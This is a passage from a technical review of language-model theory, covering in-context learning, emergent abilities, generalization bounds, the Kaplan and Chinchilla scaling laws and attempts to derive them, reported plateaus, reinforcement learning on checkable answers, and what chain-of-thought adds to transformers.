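The proof assumes that each document is generated by a hidden Markov model, a simple random process, that the language model has learned this process perfectly, and that the concept in the prompt also occurs in the training data. In experiments on artificial text of this kind, both transformers and an older type of network learned in context, and this ability depended on the text having hidden concepts. Larger models also learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory can't explain because it covers only the distribution of the text.

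Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested what happens when the prompt contains a task that the training data did not. They used linear functions of 8 numbers, up to 16 noisy examples per prompt, and a fixed set of M training functions. Two ideal predictors served as comparisons. One knows the M functions and averages them, giving function i a weight proportional to

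exp(−(sum of squared errors of function i on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the Bayesian answer if only those M functions exist, and it gives the lowest possible training loss. The other predictor, ridge regression, is the Bayesian answer if any linear function can occur. To see the difference, suppose that the training functions were y = x and y = 3x, and the examples come from y = 2.4x. With enough examples the memorizing predictor settles on a slope of 3, while ridge regression approaches 2.4.

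When trained on up to about 64 functions, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new functions. With more functions, it moved towards ridge regression. More training on the same functions brought the model closer to the memorizing predictor below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, and closer to ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the model could solve new tasks almost as well as possible because it did not completely minimize its training loss.

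Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) keeps the Bayesian account by applying it to the choice between the two predictors. Training favors both a good fit to the data and simplicity. Ridge regression fits almost as well as storing 30,000 functions, and it is much simpler. A model of this trade-off closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training.

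### In-context learning as gradient descent

Bayesian accounts describe what the model computes, but they leave open how its layers compute it. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a possible mechanism. Suppose a prompt contains N examples, with inputs x(i) and outputs y(i). Start a linear model with all its weights at zero and take one step of gradient descent on its average squared error. Its prediction for a new input x is then

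(η/N) Σ y(i) (x(i)·x)

An attention layer compares the current position with each earlier one by a dot product and uses the results to weight a sum of information from those positions. A layer that compares inputs and adds up outputs computes exactly this formula if it omits the softmax, the step in standard attention that turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1.

Each additional layer can take another step of gradient descent. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the learning rate is 0.2, the first layer moves the slope from 0 to 1, the second moves it to 1.5 and the third to 1.75. For a new input of 3, the prediction goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching the right answer of 6. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this type on regression tasks, it ended up almost identical to one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks learned a faster version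 of gradient descent that corrects for the shape of the loss.

They expected this to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do, and later work on language models supports that caution. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared in-context learning in Meta's language model LLaMA-7B with actual gradient descent on the same examples. The two methods changed the model's outputs in different ways, and the order of the examples affected each method differently. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) examined earlier evidence that the two are similar in real language models and found that untrained models, which can't learn in context at all, scored about as well on the same measures. In 2026, Maleki and colleagues still described the hypothesis as debated and noted that most rigorous results on in-context learning cover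 only linear regression or a single layer of linear attention.

### What researchers found inside trained models

The best-known mechanism in real language models is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described it in 2022. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Krol" and later reaches "Ada" again. An attention head in an early layer has labelled each word with the word before it, so "Krol" carries the label "preceded by Ada". In a later layer, the induction head matches the second "Ada" to that label and raises the probability of "Krol" as the next word. This works even for names that never occurred in training.

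Induction heads form within a short stretch of training, and the models' ability to use earlier text improves sharply at the same time. In small attention-only models, disabling these heads removed most of this ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the two changes coincide.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt disabled attention heads in 12 language models. They found that learning a task from examples depended mainly on function vector heads, which produce a compact code for the task, rather than on induction heads. The difference was greatest in the larger models. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, so induction heads may mainly help models develop in-context learning rather than carry it out once training is done.

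The evidence on the Bayesian account is also mixed. Gan and colleagues describe an experiment on 12 models, including GPT-3, in which random labels in the examples reduced performance only slightly. This suggests that the examples mostly help a model recognize the task and the format. When researchers systematically swapped the labels in another experiment, small models tended to ignore the swap, while large ones could follow it. Large models therefore seem to learn something from the examples.

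Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes ran a stricter test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). If a Bayesian forecaster sees some coin flips and then simulates more from its own forecast, its average forecast shouldn't drift, because it has learned nothing new. The language models' forecasts did drift. But *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a simple Bayesian formula with a few fitted numbers predicts large models' behavior well. In the formula, each example adds evidence for a concept, and directly changing the model's internal activity shifts the starting odds. The formula also predicts an S-shaped learning curve, like the rise from 10% to 93% in the nationality example. Bayesian inference is probably a good approximation of what these models do in some settings, but it is wrong as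 an exact account.

Researchers can derive much of this behavior for the small regression models, but for language models they can only describe it and make some predictions. Gan and colleagues call the mechanism an open question.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that one couldn't predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This would be a problem for both theory and safety, because the next model might have abilities that nobody had tested for.

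Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. If mistakes on different digits are independent, the scores are:

| Accuracy per digit | Share of answers fully right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
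| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a series of models that improves steadily from 50% to 99% accuracy per digit seems to make no progress for a while and then improve suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One was this kind of exact match, and the other gave credit on multiple-choice questions only if the model gave the right option the highest probability. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when scored with partial credit. The researchers also produced artificial "emergence" in image networks by choosing a strict scoring rule.

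Averaging over easy and hard questions can have a similar effect, as Zhao explains. Suppose that as models grow, accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on the easy half of a test and rises from 20% to 40% on the hard half. The average stays at 50%. If both halves then improve, the average suddenly starts to rise, even though accuracy on the hard half had been rising all along.

The jumps still matter. Someone who needs the sum wants all ten digits right, and the smooth score is useful for forecasting only if one knows in advance which score to track and how it translates into finished work. Some jumps also remain under smoother scores. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on several tests, even with continuous scoring, models stayed near chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

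Sudden changes also happen during the training of a single model. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI were trying to teach small models arithmetic, but the models memorized the sums they saw and failed on new ones. According to MIT Technology Review, they accidentally left some runs going for days and found that the models could then do new sums. They called this grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues later analyzed a small transformer that had learned addition with numbers that wrap around, as on a clock. It represented numbers as angles and combined them with trigonometry. The circuit for this grew gradually, starting well before accuracy on new sums jumped. The change in behavior was real and abrupt, but someone who knew what to measure could have anticipated it.

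By 2026 the dispute had shifted from whether emergence exists toward which kind a given jump is. Zhao concludes that scoring and mixtures of questions partly explain many reported jumps, and that others reflect real transitions. He asks anyone who claims a new mechanism to find it inside the model and show that removing it removes the ability. Researchers have done this for small models, but not for most of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list.

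### Generalization bounds for language models

Classical theory has done better on prediction error. Compression bounds, which depend on a trained model's compressed size, now cover real language models. Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues computed the first useful ones in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They trained a model the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) to be very compressible. The bound guaranteed a loss of at most about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing at random among 50,257 tokens. This guarantee is weak, since ordinary models of this size have a loss below 5 bits per token.

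One reason it was weak is that tokens in a document aren't independent, so the bound had to count each document as a single example. Leaving out small terms, and measuring the loss as a fraction of its largest possible value, the gap is at most

√( C ln 2 / 2n )

for a model compressed to C bits and n examples. Take a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, that trained on 2 trillion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 2 billion of them and the bound is 2.2, which is useless. If every token counted, it would be 0.07.

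In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues showed how to count every token as a data point, using results about sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. This gave meaningful bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) gives a bound that depends on the number of parameters per token, the variance of the loss and the error from storing weights at low precision. When developers increase parameters and data together, the number of parameters per token stays constant while the variance and the error shrink, so the bound is tighter for larger models.

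These results show that theory can work around the failure of the independence assumption. But the token-level bounds only cover new next tokens in contexts from the training data, so they don't guarantee good predictions on new documents, let alone correct answers to questions. Like earlier compression bounds, they also don't explain why the trained model can be compressed well. Because models see most text only once, people already had good reason to expect a small gap between training and test error. It is harder to explain why the training error gets so low.

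### New regime or familiar networks?

Gan and colleagues argue for a new regime. They call the theory of language models "disproportionately nascent" compared with the engineering. They say this is because the models are too large and language is too varied for the usual analysis, and because the models show phenomena that smaller ones don't, including in-context learning, scaling laws and hallucination (confidently producing false statements).

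The second reason is overstated. Garg and colleagues found in-context learning in a transformer with 9.5 million parameters, and Xie and colleagues found it even in an older type of network. Researchers fit scaling laws mostly to small models. Large models seem to be new in having so many of these abilities together without being trained for each one.

Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, takes the opposite view. She told MIT Technology Review that large models may fit classical statistics well if their complexity isn't measured by the number of parameters, and that the necessary mathematics already exists. Hallucination, a much-discussed failure of language models, is a good example in her favor because old tools explain it. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used a statistical estimate from the 1950s to show that a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities must make up some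 facts. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, one should expect it to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result doesn't apply to a model later trained to admit ignorance.

Even if existing mathematics is enough to explain language models, existing theory may not be, because someone still has to describe the data. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Raventós and colleagues, who kept the network and training method the same and changed only the number of tasks in the data. The transformer went from recalling its training tasks to solving new ones, a difference that a theory of the network alone could not have predicted. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in real text, or at what number this change would happen.

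Language models are therefore a new regime for questions about what a model can do, but mostly a familiar one for questions about optimization and prediction error. That complicates the argument that a new paradigm brings a theory gap. With language models, a large gap opened while the training method stayed nearly the same, because people used the networks for far more than the old theory described. Some of the missing theory could also outlast today's networks, since a successor that learned from the same text would have the same structure in its data, even if it didn't use gradient descent.

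## Scaling laws and the attempts to derive them

The best available guide to how low a language model's error will get is a formula fitted to experiments:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to giving the right next token a probability of about 14%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They interpret the three terms as follows:

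- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It isn't zero, because nobody can always know which word comes next.
- A/N^α is the loss due to limited size. Even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the perfect predictor.
- B/D^β is the loss due to limited training, since the model sees a finite amount of text and takes a finite number of steps.

All five constants come from the fit. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as resources increase. With an exponent of 0.35, ten times the data shrinks the data term by a factor of about 2.2.

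Existing theory predicted the exponents poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave 0.34 for the size term and 0.28 for the data term. For size, they cite a result for two-layer networks that suggests 1/2. For data, 1/2 is the best exponent that a standard guarantee for gradient methods allows.

### Two answers on model size

Joel Hestness and colleagues reported power laws for several kinds of network in 2017. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made them a planning tool for language models. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and similar trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of deviation.

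Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the computing budget. By this rule, a developer with 100 times the computing budget should train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, because in Kaplan and colleagues' fits the loss fell faster with data than with model size. The reason Kaplan and colleagues gave was that larger models need less text to reach a given loss.

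Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, concluded that such models were far too large for their training data. In their analysis, model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times the computing power calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computing power as Gopher's training had. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests and needed much less computing power to run.

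Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered on the same schedule regardless of how long a model trained. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of it to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues hadn't counted the parameters that store word embeddings, which are a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann and colleagues' study with small models and left out those parameters, they got an exponent close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73.

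*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that corrected the older set-up step by step. Counting the computation in the last layer brought the exponent to 0.70. Fixing the warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate rises, brought it to 0.60, and tuning the optimizer brought it to 0.52. That last result didn't involve lowering the learning rate, so Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have given the right advice but been wrong about the main reason for it.

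Both groups' curves fitted their own data well. An error in counting parameters that hardly matters within the measured range can still lead to bad advice about a model 100 times larger.

### Refitting the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a figure, then fitted the formula again:

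| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The original error bars were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, in line with their two other methods. The new constants also give about 20.

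*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also found that the reported parameter counts differ by up to 15% from what a standard formula gives for models of those dimensions. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also held despite this discrepancy.

With the refitted constants, the formula accounts for Chinchilla's advantage:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss above E |
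|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little training. Making the model four times smaller raised the loss by 0.03, while training it on more text lowered the loss by about 0.06.

E makes the exponents hard to compare across studies, because nobody can observe it directly and Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their formula. For a model so large that its size no longer matters, the refitted data term falls from 1.06 to 0.46 between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, which is an exponent of 0.37. The total loss, which includes E, falls only from 2.88 to 2.28. That looks like a power law with an exponent of 0.10, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues reported. Anyone who claims to derive the exponent has to specify whether they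 mean the one for the data term or the one for the total loss.

### A power law from a list of patterns

It is easy to get a power law out of a simple model. Suppose that text contains an endless list of patterns, and that not knowing pattern k adds k^−(1+a) to the error. Suppose also that n examples teach a network the n strongest patterns. The remaining error is the sum over all the patterns it hasn't learned, which is close to an integral:

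Σ k^−(1+a) over k > n ≈ ∫ k^−(1+a) dk from n to infinity = n^−a / a

With a = 0.3, the error is about 0.84 after 100 examples, 0.42 after 1,000 and 0.21 after 10,000. Ten times the data halves the error, because 10^−0.3 is 0.50. Each halving takes ten times as much data as the one before, and people can mistake this slowing improvement for a plateau.

The exponent depends on how the network learns as well as on the list of patterns. Suppose instead that k^−(1+a) is proportional to how often pattern k occurs, and that a network learns a pattern only after seeing it. Rare patterns take longer to appear, so the network learns only about n^(1/(1+a)) patterns from n examples, and the error falls as n^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 0.3, the exponent drops to 0.23, and ten times as much data reduces the error to 59% of its previous value.

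Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that real scaling laws arise in this way. They suggested that language modelling consists of many discrete skills and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. To test this, they looked for the skills in a small language model by grouping tokens that push the model's parameters in similar directions. They tentatively found that the group sizes roughly followed the required power law. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) lists three artificial settings for which theorists have since proved a version of the idea.

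The fitted constants can also be used to test this account. If a model with N parameters can store about N skills, a size exponent of a implies a data exponent of a/(1+a), so a size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26. Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated a data exponent of 0.28, which is close to 0.26, but the refitted value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The refitted value counts against the simplest version of the account, but not against versions in which skills differ in how much data or storage they need.

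### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Another explanation is geometric. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but faces vary in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and expression. The photographs therefore lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

If n examples are spread over a surface with d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to n^(−1/d). A network that draws straight lines between its examples makes an error proportional to the square of this distance, so its squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the distance, or n^(−4/d). The scaling exponent is therefore 4/d, which is 0.4 for 10 dimensions.

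Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed this account in 2020. The test is to measure the dimension separately and compare it with the exponent. Their predictions held in small networks that learned from other networks, where they could choose the dimension. The account is much harder to test in language. Until people agree on E, even a perfect measurement of the dimension would be hard to interpret, because Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent of 0.095 implies a surface with 42 dimensions, while the refitted 0.37 implies 11. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, also consider theories of this type difficult to test directly in large language models.

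### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues came closest to calculating an exponent from measurements of text. They start from two regularities:

- Words that are further apart are less strongly related. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−b.
- A longer context makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit as n^−g.

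With D tokens of training text, chance alone produces apparent correlations of size about 1/√D. A model can therefore learn to use a token n places back only if n^−b is larger than that, which limits its useful context to about D^(1/(2b)) tokens. If the model makes good use of everything within that range, the loss depends mainly on what lies beyond it, and falls as

D^(−g/(2b))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by OpenAI's models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured b = 0.88 and g = 0.325. With these values, the theory predicts that ten times the text extends the useful context 3.7 times and cuts the remaining loss by about 35%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.185. The predicted exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. They trained small transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of both kinds of text, and the measured slopes agreed with the predictions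 over most of the range. In a stricter test, they rescaled the learning curves for different context lengths as the theory specifies, and the curves roughly coincided, as predicted.

Estimating g required training models, so this isn't quite a prediction in advance. But g was about the same for several model designs, including one that isn't a transformer, so it seems to be a property of the text.

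The tests reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000. In the Wikipedia text, the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the scaling law for that text should change slope once models have enough data to use context beyond that distance.

### Exponents from the network itself

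All these accounts trace the power law to the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that scaling laws require power-law structure in the data. Transformers trained to predict random walks on a network of points followed scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no such structure.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from the way transformers work and are the same for a wide range of data. Their formula is

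L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + E

where τ is training time (the learning rate added up over all steps), m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers.

The width term comes from superposition, in which a model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the features share directions and interfere. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. The depth term comes from averaging. If many layers do similar work and make partly independent errors, the independent part of the average squared error falls as 1/ℓ.

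The time term comes from softmax, the step that turns a list of scores into probabilities. To put nearly all the probability on one option, the network needs large differences between scores, so the typical size s of the scores has to keep growing. The network then remains unsure only about inputs for which the two best options are nearly tied. The share of such inputs shrinks as 1/s, and so does the loss. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/s², which means that training slows down as the scores grow:

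ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ τ^(1/3) and the loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. Doubling both width and depth multiplies the parameter count by eight and halves both terms, so the size exponent is 1/3. When a model sees each text once, training time is roughly proportional to data, so the data exponent is also 1/3. The refitted values of 0.35 and 0.37 are within two standard errors of 1/3. Liu and Gore's formula also fits the losses of three families of models.

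However, these data existed before the theory, and one of the families, Pythia, covers only a narrow range of sizes. Liu and Gore also left out runs with little training, for which they don't expect the formula to hold. Their view, which they call a hypothesis, doesn't explain the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃. These determine the best number of tokens per parameter, so developers would still have to find the rule of 20 by experiment.

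Liu and colleagues tested the softmax mechanism more directly in the open models Pythia and OLMo. The training part of the loss fell with an exponent close to 1/3. The scores in some attention heads grew at the predicted rate, but those in the output layer didn't. They then trained a small model to copy another model's raw scores, which bypasses the output softmax, and the 1/3 exponent remained. The group had earlier claimed that the output layer was the bottleneck, but these results led them to think it is attention, which has to concentrate on a few relevant tokens.

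*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the depth term using a toy model that had to find the two most relevant examples in its context and average their labels. With linear attention, which omits softmax and is easier to analyse, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax, the loss above a floor kept falling in proportion to 1/ℓ, whatever the structure of the data. Earlier theory had tied the benefit of depth to the data, but it covered only linear attention, and omitting softmax changed how the loss depended on depth.

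### What would settle it

Cagnetta and colleagues predict different exponents for the stories and the Wikipedia articles, both well below 1/3, whereas Liu and Gore predict 1/3 for both. Experiments support each prediction, partly because they measure different things. Cagnetta and colleagues trained their models on limited text for long enough to learn as much as they could from it, while Liu and Gore consider a single pass through the data. Liu and colleagues also object that Cagnetta and colleagues ignored the irreducible loss E when analysing their data.

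A fair test would be to train models in a single pass on texts with clearly different statistics, subtract E, and check whether the exponent changes. Hoffmann and colleagues compared web text with computer code and found that the best model size grew as the compute budget to the power 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code. These powers depend only on the ratio of α to β, so both exponents could still be much larger for code.

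Which explanation is right matters to developers who run short of new text. Liu and Gore think the number of steps limits training, so developers could make further progress by reusing the text they have. In Cagnetta and colleagues' account, a model needs more text to detect weak correlations between distant words, and repeating the same text doesn't reduce the noise in those correlations.

Researchers disagree about whether a theory should predict exponents that are simple fractions. Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the exponents don't appear to be, but Liu and Gore argued two months later that they are. No framework yet predicts the exponents reliably across realistic settings. The rigorous results cover linear models, kernel methods, some two-layer networks and linear attention, but not a full transformer with softmax attention trained on text. Liu and colleagues' derivation,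 for example, assumes that the weights already point in the right direction and only need to grow, and it ignores the randomness of training on small batches.

Judged by the four grades of theory, scaling laws have had an excellent description since 2020, and it is still improving. Gan and colleagues review formulas that predict how the loss depends on the mixture of web text, books and code, with constants fitted to small models. Several partial derivations exist, but they can't all be right as general explanations. Theory has predicted an exponent from measured properties of text only for small models and short contexts. Scaling laws guide design, but the guidance comes from the fitted curves and would be much the same without the attempts to derive them.

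For a successor to today's networks, the source of the exponent matters more than its exact value. A new design trained on the same text might well have the same exponent if it comes from the statistics of text, but could have a different one if it comes from softmax. At an exponent of 1/3, halving the data term takes eight times as much text, compared with four times at 1/2. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with built-in restrictions on the positions attention has to search might learn faster, though they also consider it possible that intelligence requires this kind of search. Cagnetta and colleagues mention artificial languages that convolutional networks, the family AlexNet belongs to, learn from less data than their theory would suggest. Nobody knows whether any design can do the same with real text.

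## Reported plateaus and the turn to reasoning models, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2025, critics, journalists and one of OpenAI's founders reported that deep learning was levelling off, but they were referring to different quantities.

### Reports of a stall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known early case for a plateau in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. He cited research in which larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus objected that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which he thought was a poor measure of comprehension. The plateau he described was therefore in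 task scores. Later models did far better on tests of reasoning and common sense, though they still sometimes make things up.

Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* collects the reports of November 2024, which were about pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that companies were running out of good text. Nobody published a loss curve, so these reports rested on insiders' impressions of how quality changed between generations. Obsolete also notes that Sutskever's company had much less money than its rivals, which gave him an interest in playing down the importance of scale.

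OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The company charged 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, its standard model, and many reviewers thought the improvement was too small for the price. Many users expected GPT-5, released that August, to be another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They were disappointed, and some asked for GPT-4o back. They were judging GPT-5 by everyday questions, most of which older models could already answer, so their disappointment resembles benchmark saturation.

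The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, that March. About 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce human-level AI. The question was about what scaling could eventually achieve, so someone could give that answer and still expect years of steady improvement, though people often cite the result as evidence of a plateau.

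In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to an "age of research" with much bigger computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform the results, which is a claim about gain per unit of resources. He was also puzzled that models with such good test scores had so little economic effect. Of all these reports, his comes closest to the whole argument, because he also concluded that progress needs new ideas.

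### How steady progress can look like a plateau

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law for language models in which error falls roughly as C^−0.05, where C is computing power. With that exponent, ten times the computing power removes 11% of the error (10^−0.05 is 0.89), and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power. On a chart with a linear horizontal axis, the curve soon looks flat, although it follows the same law throughout.

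As Sinha and colleagues' formula implies, small gains can still matter a great deal on long tasks that one mistake ruins. With 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its tasks. At 99.5% it finishes 61%. The table combines the two calculations, for a model that starts with a 1% chance of error at each step and makes its mistakes independently:

| Computing power | Error per step | Tasks of 100 steps finished |
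|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.89% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.79% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50% | 61% |

The last column rises more visibly than the error falls, but nobody can buy a million times more computing power. If scale were the only way to halve the error rate, progress would stall in practice even if the scaling law still held. Companies needed a cheaper way to cut errors, and OpenAI had released a model that used one before the November 2024 reports.

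### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

That model was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in preview in September 2024. It does better when it works for longer. Obsolete quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who cited a precedent from poker in which letting a program think about a hand for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Obsolete also noted that OpenAI's chart of o1's progress had a logarithmic axis for computing power, so this way of improving also has diminishing returns.

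To train such a model, developers need questions whose answers a computer can check. A program can compare the final number with the known solution to a math problem, or run a piece of code on a set of tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at the same question, with up to about 12,000 tokens of working in each.
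2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program works out how far each reward r(i) is above or below the average of the group, in standard deviations. This is the advantage of the attempt:

A(i) = (r(i) − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

4. Gradient descent makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely, with a limit on how much one update can count.

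For example, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The method rewards rare successes more strongly, so if only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been 3.87. But if all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The checker also scores only the result, so a false start in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

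Reinforcement learning took little computing power at first. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used 100,000 graphics processor (GPU) hours for this stage, or 3.75% of the computing power used for its pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

The method works best where a model can practise. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that this is why models have been slower to learn to operate a computer than to write code, even though a program can easily check whether an online order went through. A thousand copies of a model can work on identical copies of a software project at once, but they would get blocked if they all tried the same checkout on Amazon. Developers have to build imitations of popular websites for models to practise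 on, which is slow.

### What written steps add to a transformer

Scaling laws and generalization bounds take the training data as given. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, and each update changes what it will generate next. Theorists therefore had little earlier work to build on, except about what models can do in principle by writing out steps.

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, however long the question is. One task that exposes this limit is tracking a ball under one of five cups through a list of swaps. If a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept is true, no such transformer can find the ball's final position for lists of every length when it must answer immediately. The task is easy if the transformer can output the ball's position after each swap, because each step needs only the previous position and the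 next swap.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). For a slightly idealized transformer, they proved that the power depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input:

- A number of steps that grows only logarithmically adds little.
- A number proportional to the length is enough for the cups and for every other yes-or-no task that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do.
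- A polynomial number, such as the square of the length, covers exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

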